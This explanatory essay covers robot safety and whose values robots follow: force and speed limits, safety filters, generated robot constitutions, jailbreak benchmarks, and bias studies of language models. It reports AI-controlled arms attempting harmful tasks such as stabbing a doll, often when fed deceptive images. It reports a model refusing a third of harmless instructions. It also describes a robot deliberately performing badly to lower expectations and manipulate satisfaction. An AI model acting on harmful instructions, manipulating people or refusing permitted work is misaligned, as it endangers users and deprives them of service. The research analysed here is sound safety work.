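A robot could avoid most misunderstandings by asking about everything, but it might then save the person little work. In another of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. Using KnowNo, it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. The robot completed 74% of the tasks with KnowNo and 38% without any help, so the questions helped. Most people would still find it tiring to be asked at more than half of the steps.

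KnowNo is designed to keep the list of options short, which does not always mean asking fewer questions. It also applies one threshold to every decision, although some mistakes matter much more than others. The off-switch calculation offers one way to include the stakes. When the robot was 99% sure of the route, asking a perfect judge gained only 0.06, too little to justify a question that took 0.2 worth of the person's time and attention. If the bad outcome were a ruined laptop, at −60 instead of −6, asking would gain 0.6, so the robot should ask. This is like the stopping rule for comparisons, except that it measures the expected loss the answer would prevent rather than how much the robot would learn.

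People can also show a robot what they want while they work. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that asking people about imagined situations burdens them, and that their answers may not match what they want during the task. In his example, a robot puts a dish on the wrong shelf, the person moves it, and the robot infers that blue dishes go at the bottom. The person corrects one mistake instead of answering questions. This works well when mistakes are easy to undo, but a robot carrying hot coffee past a laptop should ask first.

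## What protects people when prediction and learning fail?

Asking first only helps if the robot recognises that it needs to ask. A robot that mistakes a resting hand for a folded napkin will carry the mug straight towards it without asking. Protection against such errors has to work even when the robot is wrong about what the person wants and what they will do next. The oldest protections are limits on a machine's force and speed near people, which an engineer can check with a force gauge and a stopwatch.

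### Limits on force and speed

The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers the whole installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds. The new edition incorporated a 2016 technical specification on robots that share space with people. It also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an otherwise harmless arm can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

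One protection in the standard allows contact but caps its force and pressure. Under the 2016 figures, a robot arm that traps somebody's hand against a table may press with up to 140 newtons, but the limit for the face is 65. A brief blow to a hand that is free to recoil may reach twice the trapping limit. Pressure needs its own cap because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 3.5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over the 40 square centimetres of a mug's base, but 1,400 through the tips of a fork with a total area of 0.1 square centimetres. The fork's pressure is several times what the specification allows anywhere on the hand.

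A cap on force also implies a cap on speed. The specification treats a collision as two masses meeting through a spring:

peak force = speed × √(stiffness × m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂))

For the chest, it uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and limits the force of a brief impact to 280 newtons. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. At 20 kilograms, the limit falls to 0.49 metres per second.

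The other protection keeps a moving robot from reaching the person at all. The robot monitors the distance between them and slows or stops before it becomes too small. Suppose the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes to a halt in 0.3 seconds. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume that they are approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. With 20 centimetres added for sensor error and an outstretched hand, the minimum distance is

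1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

The minimum distance is the sum of the distance the person covers before the arm stops, the distance the arm covers before it starts braking, its braking distance and an allowance. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking force, the minimum distance is 51 centimetres. An arm that slows as somebody approaches can therefore keep working much closer to them than one that always moves at full speed.

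These rules don't depend on θ, β or a list of goals, so errors in those can't weaken them. But they don't account for hazards such as spilled coffee. Braking from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds raises the liquid by about 1.4 centimetres at one edge of a mug 8 centimetres wide, even before it sloshes. A full mug would therefore spill during a stop that satisfied every limit on force and distance. The standard leaves such hazards to the installer's required risk assessment, which is practical for a factory cell with one known task but much harder for a home robot that may pick up anything.

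### When stopping is the danger

A robot arm bolted to a table becomes safer when it stops, and most protective systems for industrial robots rely on this. A two-legged robot has to keep making small movements to stay upright, so it falls if a safety system cuts power to its motors.

Suppose the robot, 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kilograms, topples like a rigid pole. Its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than ten times the speed limit worked out for the arm and the chest. The direction of the fall is uncontrolled, and the robot can hit anyone within 1.7 metres. Stepping back, kneeling or sitting down would be safer, but each takes time and needs working motors, sensors and software, any of which may have failed. If the robot needs 2 seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time.

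ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, is meant to fill this gap and should appear by mid-2028. At the current shipping rate, a great many humanoids will be at work before then. Their makers can apply the contact limits to the robots' arms, but they must make their own case that the whole machine can reach a safe posture.

### Overriding the policy at the edge

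Fixed distances suit an arm with simple, well-known motions, but a robot that runs on a large learned model may produce almost any motion. For such a robot, a safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors. The filter doesn't need information about how the model produced the command, so it can protect people from a vision-language-action model as well as from a conventional planner.

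The filter's designer first defines the forbidden states, such as the arm touching a person. The designer then works out which other states lead there inevitably. An arm 10 centimetres from somebody's face hasn't touched them, but if it needs 15 centimetres to brake, it is already too late. One way to find all such states, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the encounter as a game between the robot and the person:

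V(state) = the smallest gap that will occur if the robot does its best to avoid contact and the person does the worst

If V is positive, the robot can still avoid a collision. While V is well above zero, the filter leaves the policy's commands unchanged. As V approaches zero, the filter replaces the policy's command with the one that best preserves the gap.

A filter that waits until the last moment has to brake hard. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. For example, the designer might require a gap of at least 10 centimetres, treat any distance beyond that as the margin, and let the margin shrink each second by at most twice its current size. At 40 centimetres from the person, the margin is 30 centimetres, so the arm may approach at up to 60 centimetres per second. At 15 centimetres, it may approach at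 only 10 centimetres per second. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's command. The arm then never decelerates at more than 1.2 metres per second squared, so the coffee rises by about half a centimetre, instead of 1.4 centimetres under hard braking.

It is difficult to design for the case where "the person does the worst". Someone determined to touch the arm can always do so once it has stopped, so designers usually count only collisions with a moving robot. Even then, the assumed speed of the person's hand largely determines how fast the robot can work. The table gives the highest speed at which the arm from the stopping example could approach and still stop in time, leaving out the 20-centimetre allowance.

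| Distance to the hand | Hand stays still | Hand approaches at 0.5 m/s | Hand approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1.69 m/s | 1.26 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 30 cm | 1.12 m/s | 0.70 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.72 m/s | 0.33 m/s | Must stop |

At a small table, the robot that plans for the worst case spends most of its time moving slowly or waiting, while the one that assumes a still hand works quickly but is unprepared when someone reaches for the laptop. A designer can compromise by guarding only against likely movements, as forecast by a model, and widening that set when the person stops behaving as predicted, as confidence-aware forecasts do. But the safety guarantee then holds only while the person's movements stay within the forecast, so a prediction error can again cause a collision. It seems sensible to use forecasts to decide how early to slow down, and to keep a cruder limit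 in place for when they fail.

Reachability also takes a lot of computation. A seven-jointed arm has 14 dimensions of position and velocity, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 100 trillion cells, even before the person's state is included. Designers therefore simplify the model or train a neural network to approximate V, but an approximation can be wrong at the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to act.

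In their survey, Kim and colleagues separate safety claims backed by formal guarantees from those backed by statistical and empirical evidence. They note that filters can provide formal guarantees, but only under the dynamics the designer has modelled. They find formal support weakest for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as most housework. They also warn that making one layer of a robot safer doesn't make the whole robot safe, because a valid plan can still produce a dangerous movement.

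### Filters that learn what failure looks like

Spills are harder to write into a safety filter than distances, because whether coffee leaves the mug depends on how full the mug is, how the liquid is already moving and what the arm does next. Writing equations for every liquid and container in a kitchen is impractical.

In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed latent safety filters for failures of this kind. The robot learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short internal summary and predicts how each action will change that summary. People label examples of failure, and a classifier learns to recognise them from the summary. The filter runs the reachability calculation inside the world model to find situations where failure has become unavoidable. It can intervene while the coffee is still in the mug, because it has learned that the mug's current tilt and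 speed usually lead to a spill.

The method covers hazards that are easy to recognise but hard to define, but every error in the world model carries over to the filter. If the robot has only carried half-full mugs, its model may predict that a full one will behave in the same way, and the filter will allow a movement that spills it. The filter can reduce this risk by treating any situation in which the model's predictions are uncertain as unsafe, but the robot will then stop needlessly more often. This doesn't help when a prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. The filter also learns only the failures that somebody thought to label, which is the same problem that missing features cause for learned rewards.

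### Harm that depends on meaning

None of these filters would stop the arm from gently handing the mug to a toddler, because there is no collision, the force is low and the coffee stays in the mug. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give nearly the same example of a common-sense fact about physical safety in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*: a robot should not hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean. Serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy and leaving a soft toy on a hot stove both violate it.

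A programmer can't list every such hazard in advance. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write the list instead. The researchers call the result a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that a developer puts before every request to the model controlling the robot.

The process starts with a harmless frame from a video of everyday work in a home or office. A vision-language model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edits the picture. This gives the researchers thousands of dangerous scenes that they could never stage safely. The vision-language model then generates several contexts for the picture and writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. Context matters because picking up a chainsaw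 may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler. The model also writes rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Thousands of rules like this overlap and sometimes conflict. The researchers tried three ways of turning them into a constitution: picking a random subset, having a language model summarise the whole list by theme, and merging the rules one at a time. The last method produced the best constitutions. It adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.

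The next step is amendment. A language model generates a situation in which following a rule would lead to the wrong result, then rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more exceptions. For example, Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient. The amended law allows for minimising harm overall. After ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy.

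Amending one generated constitution raised its alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The highest score for any generated constitution was 84.3%, above the scores for human-written constitutions and for the same kind of model with no constitution.

### What an alignment score of 80.6% measures

Sermanet and colleagues show a model a situation, an instruction and the constitution, and ask whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match people's votes on whether the instruction is desirable. Amending the constitution would reduce the number of wrong answers from 313 to 194 for every 1,000 instructions.

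The model has to judge strictly by the constitution, so a dangerous instruction that no rule covers lowers its score. This probably explains much of the gain from amending the constitution. Amending a rule about chainsaws may produce a broader one that also covers peanuts.

The score weights all mistakes equally, so those 194 errors could all be harmless requests that the robot refused or all be hazards that it missed. Desirability is also broader than safety, since people may vote against an instruction because it is rude or wasteful. Many of the computer-generated questions can be answered from the wording alone, without the picture. To fix this, the researchers wrote another 159 instructions by hand, such as placing either paper or a finger under an object, where only the image shows which is dangerous.

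The researchers created other questions by using a language model to turn 2023 emergency-department reports from American hospitals into short scenarios, told by the injured person or by somebody who could have helped. Constitutions generated only from edited images also improved the answers to these text questions, which is good evidence that the rules generalise beyond those images.

A short, general constitution leaves more to the model's own judgement, which works as long as that judgement is sound. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when the underlying model was compromised. They don't recommend one constitution for all robots, since laws and customs differ, and they want people to review and edit any generated rules before use.

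They also propose, but did not build, a "safety brain" that would run the check on separate, protected hardware, inspecting each instruction on its way from the robot's main model to its body. A constitution in the same prompt as the user's request is only as secure as the model that processes both.

### A 43% gain near people

Google DeepMind has since moved some of this work into its robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents the company's newest vision-language-action model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the system includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts. In DeepMind's evaluations, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby.

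Safe completion can rise because the robot finishes its task more often, because it avoids unwanted contact more often, or both, and the percentage doesn't show which. Suppose the older system made 200 attempts near a person, of which 100 succeeded safely, 80 failed harmlessly and 20 ended in unwanted contact. If the newer system succeeds safely 143 times, fails harmlessly 37 times and still makes contact 20 times, safe completion has risen by 43% but the person is no safer. The same rise could come from turning all 20 contacts and 23 of the harmless failures into safe successes. For somebody sitting at the table, the rate of unwanted contact matters more than the rise in safe completion.

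DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that measures how well a robot's model resists unsafe instructions. It compares Gemini 4 Argon, the general model that now supervises the robot's decisions, with Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that Google DeepMind (2026) introduced in July to plan a robot's tasks and talk with people. Press accounts of the results differ.

| Account | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
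|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 82% | 99.5% |
| UA.News | 73.5% | 98.8% |

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* takes its figures from Ars Technica and reports a benchmark of 1,500 prompts. The two accounts may be quoting different measures from the same release. Both show a large improvement, but the gap isn't trivial. Over 1,500 prompts, 99.5% would mean seven or eight failures and 98.8% would mean 18.

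### When robots simply follow the instruction

In its September 2026 test, RoboHarm, the testing company Robocurve gave real robot arms harmful instructions and recorded what they did. The five tasks involved a blade or an electrical, fire or chemical hazard, and the only human-like target was a doll. The general models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and the specialised robot model MolmoAct2, from the research institute Ai2, each controlled the arms in 100 trials. Tom's Hardware reported the results in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

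| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted the task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused the task with the doll every time and attempted the other four tasks in all 80 trials. The doll task was also the only one whose instruction named a violent act, so, as Tom's Hardware points out, the test can't show whether Fable reacted to the wording or to the target. If it reacted to the wording, it may fail to refuse dangerous requests in a home, where most of them sound ordinary.

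MolmoAct2 completed few harmful tasks because it completes few tasks of any kind. It also cannot refuse in words (Digital Trends, *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*), so we can't judge from its failures how cautious it is. The other two models also failed at some of the harmful tasks they attempted, which protected people. If Fable had attempted the same number of harmful tasks but succeeded at Astra's rate, it would have completed about 49 instead of 34.

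The test was small, with one scene and one wording per task and 20 trials for each model. A model that never refuses in 20 trials could have a true refusal rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 8% of the trials ended because an arm overheated, and Robocurve counted most of those as failed attempts. Leaving them out would raise each model's completion rate slightly.

In a second Robocurve test in November, five models attempted the harmful task in 81 of 300 trials (27%) with accurate camera images, according to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). In September, the three models had attempted it in 83% of trials. The two tests used different sets of models, so the drop doesn't show that robots became safer in two months, and neither figure would transfer to a robot in somebody's kitchen. The comparison within the November test is more informative because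 it used the same models throughout. They attempted the task in 88% and 97% of trials in two other conditions, where the images showed the scene less accurately.

That result matters even if nobody tries to deceive a household robot. Steam, glare and a dirty lens also make images less accurate, and a model that refuses only when it clearly sees the hazard will refuse less often in a steamy kitchen. A more cautious robot would stop and look again when its view is poor.

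### From judging a hazard to moving safely

Most semantic safety benchmarks test how a model judges a situation, and a high score is not a reliable forecast of how a robot will behave. The best direct evidence for this is the gap that Bhamidipaty and colleagues found between how Claude models behaved in writing and how they behaved when controlling a simulated robot. A model that correctly answers that a toddler should not be handed a knife can still hand one over if it hasn't recognised the toddler or has lost track of what is in the gripper.

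To act safely, the robot has to see the child, recognise that the coffee is hot, plan a route that keeps the coffee away from the child, and move in time. If it managed each step 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would manage all four only 81% of the time. A written question tests the second step but not the first, because the description already mentions the child.

A model that fails to recognise a hazard in a plain description is unlikely to avoid it when controlling a robot arm, so a low judgement score is a good reason not to let it control one. A high score still needs support from tests in which the robot moves, with contact, spills and near misses counted separately from success.

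Timing is another obstacle. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command. If the stop command in the earlier example arrived half a second late, the arm and the approaching person would move another 1.3 metres closer together before the arm began to brake, and the minimum distance would grow from 1.09 to 2.39 metres. A large model can recognise that coffee is dangerous near a toddler, but it is the wrong component to use for stopping the arm in the last few centimetres.

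Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. Its models can detect a person entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated stop has to keep working when a sensor or processor fails, and its maker has to show how rarely the stop will fail. Nobody can yet provide such evidence for the judgement of a large neural network.

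The two kinds of protection can work together if the slow one acts early. Before the arm lifts the mug, the large model could identify the child, set a wide zone around them that the arm must not enter while holding anything hot, and pass that zone to a fast filter beside the motors. The filter would then keep the mug out of the zone without having to recognise the hazard itself. If the large model misses the child, the filter has no zone to enforce. The limits on speed and force still apply, but they won't prevent the coffee from burning the child.

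## Whose values should a robot follow when people disagree?

A safety filter can keep hot coffee away from somebody once a person has decided how large the forbidden zone should be. If the arm serves coffee in a care home lounge, several people could claim that decision. A resident wants her coffee hot and within reach. The nurse wants to prevent burns, the resident's daughter wants the robot's camera left on so she can check on her mother, and the company that operates the robot wants it to finish its round quickly. A visitor crossing the room also wants to avoid being burned, but he has given the robot no demonstrations, answers or pushes to learn from.

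People disagree even when no one's safety is at stake. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 participants tried two versions of a robot's behaviour. Fourteen preferred one, 15 preferred the other and three had no preference. If a designer chose one version for everyone, nearly half of the participants would get the one they liked less.

### When the average suits nobody

Suppose the only feature is the distance between the mug and the resident's hand. She can reach only 15 centimetres. Her hand shakes, so the nurse wants hot coffee to stay at least 45 centimetres from it. If the robot averages the two distances, it puts the mug down at 30 centimetres, where the resident can't reach it and the nurse still worries about a spill.

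Averaging reward weights fails in a different way. If the resident's weight for distance is −1 and the nurse's is +1, the average is 0, so distance no longer affects the robot's choice. The robot will put the mug wherever is quickest, which suits only the operator.

The robot could instead score each plan for each person and compare the scores.

| Plan | Resident | Nurse | Total | Lower of the two |
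|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot mug at 10 cm | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Hot mug at 30 cm | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Hot mug at 50 cm | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Ten centimetres has the highest total. A rule that protects whoever does worst would select 30, the plan that neither of them wants. The total also depends on the scale. If we double the nurse's scores, 50 centimetres wins by 18 to 12.

The robot can't learn the right scale from people's choices, because those choices depend only on the product of β and the weights. Suppose the resident and the nurse care equally, each with a true difference of 2 between the scores of their best and worst plans, but the resident's tremor makes her choices noisier. If her β is 0.5 and the nurse's is 1.5, a robot that assumes a β of 1 for both will infer differences of 1 and 3. The nurse then counts three times as much because her hand is steadier. A designer could rescale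 everyone's scores to the same range, but that is a decision about how much each person counts, which can't be determined by collecting more data.

The best plan may be one that a robot considering only distance would never find. If the robot lets the coffee cool a little and then puts it within reach, the resident might score the result 7 and the nurse 8, which beats every plan in the table on both measures.

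### Who decides what

The simplest rule is for the robot to follow the current user's values within fixed limits. This works well for matters that affect only that user, such as how high the arm carries her mug, and the limits partly protect the visitor even if the robot doesn't know his θ. But the robot ignores the nurse's concern unless one of the limits already covers it.

Adding up scores makes more sense for small matters that everybody shares, such as how loudly the robot speaks in the lounge. For anything serious, it lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for one. If ten residents each gain 1 point from a shortcut and an eleventh loses 8, the robot takes the shortcut. Protecting the worst-off prevents this but also lets one resident who can't bear the robot stop it from serving anyone.

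Assigning roles avoids some of these problems by letting each person decide different questions. The resident decides how the robot serves her, the nurse sets a maximum temperature when there is a medical reason, and the daughter sees the camera images only if her mother agrees. The operator plans the round but can't overrule any of them. This seems the most reasonable arrangement for a care home, because the four people don't have competing preferences about the same thing. Someone still has to assign the roles and settle cases where they overlap.

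Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a way to settle such cases. They point out that most methods for personalising robots assume a single user. Their robot represents each person's reasons as arguments that support or attack the available options, and adds arguments from its own observations. Each argument and option starts with a base score between 0 and 1. The robot calculates E, the total strength of an option's supporters minus that of its attackers, and then

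strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Their example is a robot that tests older adults for frailty. Suppose a caregiver wants to repeat a walking test, but the patient doesn't feel safe and wants to stop. Repeating and stopping both start with a strength of 0.5. Each person's argument has a strength of 0.6, supports the option that person prefers and attacks the other, so the options tie. The robot then detects a risk of falling, which adds an argument of strength 0.5 that attacks repeating and supports stopping. E is now −0.5 for repeating and +0.5 for stopping, which changes the options' strengths to 0.4 and 0.6, so the robot stops the test.

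Anyone can see which argument decided the outcome, which is hard with a learned reward. But the decision depends heavily on the base scores. If somebody had set the caregiver's argument at 0.9 and the patient's at 0.3, the robot would have repeated the test despite the risk, by 0.505 to 0.495. Civit and colleagues give the options equal base scores for fairness, but one person's argument can still be given more weight than another's.

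A robot may also have to divide work between people. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated a robot that assigned tasks to 500,000 two-person teams. They scored fairness from 0 to 1 by how evenly the robot matched tasks to each person's skills and preferences. The fairest allocation scored at least 0.6 higher on fairness than the most efficient one in 7,072 teams (1.4%), so fairness and efficiency seldom conflicted severely.

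Six people then decorated virtual cookies alongside a teammate they believed to be human, and the results showed that the measure might not match what felt fair to the person doing the work. In earlier research, a similar measure had agreed with the judgement of an outside observer, such as a supervisor. A care-home manager could therefore think the robot shares out work fairly while the nurses disagree. A revised method based on equity did better with seven more participants, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

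### Robots that treat people differently

A robot can also treat people unequally without anyone asking it to. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025). They had the models complete sentences, such as one in which a manufacturing robot decides how far to trust a co-worker. They inserted descriptions of people by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. Some robot planners choose actions from probabilities like these.

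| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a co-worker | Low for people described as blind, mute, paralysed or "gypsy" | Low for Black, Nigerian and nonspeaking people, among others |
| Robot's facial expression | Sadness towards blind, paralysed and Palestinian people, among others | Disgust towards Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people |
| Security risk | About 50% chance of "high" for Iraqi people, near zero for most others | At least 70% chance of "high" for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people |

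When GPT-3.5 had to choose someone to cook dinner, it almost always preferred a non-disabled person, whatever the other person's disability. It also treated "gypsy" and "Romani" people differently, although the words refer to the same group. Both models tended to give white and able-bodied people a low priority for rescue, so the bias did not always favour dominant groups.

In a second test, four chatbots available in December 2023 judged whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted 10, ChatGPT accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. Their judgments also depended on how a task was worded. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

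No robot moved in either test, and the first forced the models to choose, with no option to answer that a person's religion was irrelevant. But a robot planner that scores a fixed list of actions forces the same choice, so the results are a fair reason for concern about that design. Hundt and colleagues call a model unsafe if it fails even once. That standard is strict, but it is hard to dispute for failures such as taking somebody's wheelchair.

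Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room. One instruction was to refuse water to a patient who spoke a foreign language. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54% of cases, with a range from 6% to 98%. Newer models tended to be safer. The median violation rate was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for those whose weights anyone can download. Some of the safer models also refused harmless instructions, including Claude Opus 4.6, which refused about a third of them.

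Those figures cover nine kinds of harm and show whether a model obeys a prejudiced order, but a model that refuses such orders may still be biased when nobody gives one. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) scored language models for stereotyping on seven kinds of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest overall scores, yet it scored 0.16 when judging whether answers were plausible and 0.91 when making decisions. A robot also makes a decision when it chooses whom to help first. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) found bias in models that work from images too. It tested five models on photographs in which only the facial features related to race and gender had been edited, and all five still treated the people differently.

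Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, found a similar bias in a navigation task. A model had to choose which of two equally distant offices a robot should deliver a document to. One belonged to Tom, 25 and Asian, and the other to Mary, 55 and American. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary. Tom and Mary differed in several ways, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

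Liu and colleagues propose adding noise to personal details before the model receives them. Suppose the model always picks whoever looks like Mary, and the system randomly swaps the two people's descriptions, leaving them correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, Mary gets 73% of the work, and with more noise, at ε = 0.1, she gets 52%. More noise also made the allocation fairer in the experiments. But a care robot sometimes needs personal details, such as who uses a wheelchair, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that too much noise would harm clinical decisions.

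Bias can also weaken the fixed limits that protect the visitor, because those limits work only if the robot detects him. Hundt and colleagues cite audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a robot's performance separately for each group, since an average can hide differences between them.

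### Distance, touch and handing things over

A robot shouldn't always treat everyone identically, because good manners vary by culture and situation. In parts of India and the Middle East, many people consider it rude to hand something over with the left hand, so a one-armed robot may need to put the item down instead. A resident may accept a robot's touch when it helps her out of bed but object to a tap on the shoulder in the lounge.

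A robot can set its distance from a person according to that person's presumed culture, as an earlier system cited by Hundt and colleagues does. They warn that roboticists often equate culture with nationality. When they prompted GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to predict how far away people would want a robot to stand, GPT-3.5 output "far" for autistic people, and Mistral 7B output "far" for Jewish people and atheists. Someone might reasonably feel shunned if they saw the robot stand closer to everyone else.

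Language models may also apply one country's manners everywhere. *Toward Human-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (Baloch and Khan, 2026) reviews studies in which ChatGPT matched American cultural patterns best. Prompts in English reduced the cultural differences in its answers, while prompts in a culture's main language improved the match. A care robot whose operator writes all its instructions in English may therefore follow local customs poorly.

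Asking people is safer than guessing from a label, and the question should specify the setting. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 people looked at pictures of indoor scenes and described in their own words how fast a robot should move there, how far it should stay from people and whether it should take a longer route. The system turned their answers into rules and weights. The participants judged the rules and explanations without seeing a robot follow them, so they might have changed their minds beside a real one.

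Care workers and residents can also help to design the robot before it arrives. Civit and colleagues note that designers usually build in caregivers' knowledge through design sessions, which sometimes include the people receiving care. Staff have good reason to take part. Hundt and colleagues cite research finding that robots meant to save labour in elder care increased the workload and deskilled the workers. A designer who consulted only managers could easily have missed these problems.

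### Preferences that change

People may agree on how a robot should behave before it arrives, then want something different after living with it. Suppose a resident kept the robot 150 centimetres away for 60 days, but for the last ten days has let it come as close as 50. A robot that averages all 70 days will stop at 136 centimetres. If it halves the weight of each day's evidence with every week that passes, it will stop at 87. Discounting old evidence faster lets the robot adapt to her changing preferences sooner, but also makes one bad day count for more.

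Her behaviour doesn't explain the change. She may have grown comfortable with the robot, or given up objecting, or her eyesight may have worsened so that she no longer notices how close it is. The robot should come closer only if she has grown comfortable with it. A new user may not have a settled preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) deals with people who are still finding out what they want, so some of their early choices are experiments. A robot that takes these choices as final may settle on something the user was only trying out. The robot should ask again from time to time, and staff should check whether silence means consent.

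### Adjusting to each other

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that robots should plan for such changes, because a robot's behaviour inevitably alters what people expect of it. In their proposal, the robot estimates a person's trust, comfort and expectations from cues such as posture and speech. Its reward has two parts, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction. The robot might therefore slow down to win back a nervous user's trust, even if this delays a delivery.

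Over time, people and robots are supposed to find and keep to an implicit social contract. For example, the resident learns that the robot's arm stops when she raises her hand, and the robot learns that she prefers not to talk over coffee.

Tsoi and colleagues warn that the same loop could reinforce bad behaviour, and that a robot able to influence someone for the better can also manipulate them. They suggest that satisfaction depends on how results compare with expectations, and that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low ones. Suppose satisfaction is quality minus expectation. If a robot provides service worth 7 to a person who expects 8, their satisfaction is −1. If the robot then performs badly until the person expects 4, it can raise their satisfaction to +3 by returning to service worth 7.

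They reply that robots influence people whether or not anyone models that influence, and that an explicit model makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how fast a robot may change someone's trust. This is a fair point, but they have not yet built the safeguards, and such a limit wouldn't prevent slow manipulation. At 1 point a month, the resident's expectations would still fall from 8 to 4 in four months.

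The evidence so far is preliminary. In one study, students took turns steering a four-legged robot after being told to do it competently or incompetently, while others rated the robot without knowing the instruction. The ratings matched the instructions fairly closely (correlation 0.69), which shows that people notice how well a robot moves. The study didn't test whether a robot and a person could adjust to each other over months.

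### The case for rules set in advance

Alternatively, accountable institutions, such as legislatures, regulators and standards bodies, could set the important rules beforehand. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that Hundt and colleagues want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. A certifier would test the robot before it was used with any residents, and could refuse to approve it.

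One argument for this is that an implicit contract leaves out anyone who isn't around to shape it, such as the visitor who spends a minute in the lounge and never teaches the robot anything. Nobody can read an implicit contract or appeal against it. The robot may also adapt to an injustice. If staff routinely serve a resident last because she speaks another language, and she has stopped complaining, a robot that learns from everyone's behaviour will serve her last too. A rule against discrimination would still apply, even if everyone had got used to how she was treated.

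Rules also settle who is responsible, because a certificate needs a named applicant. This matters because, in research cited by Hundt and colleagues, developers at each stage of building an AI system tended to see fairness as somebody else's job.

Rules take a long time to write and can't cover every individual preference. The standard for balancing robots is not due until 2028, and no regulator can specify how warm one resident likes her coffee. Institutions can also be mistaken or unrepresentative, so residents and care workers need a way to get bad rules changed. Institutions should set the limits and decide who has authority over what, and the robot should adapt within those limits.

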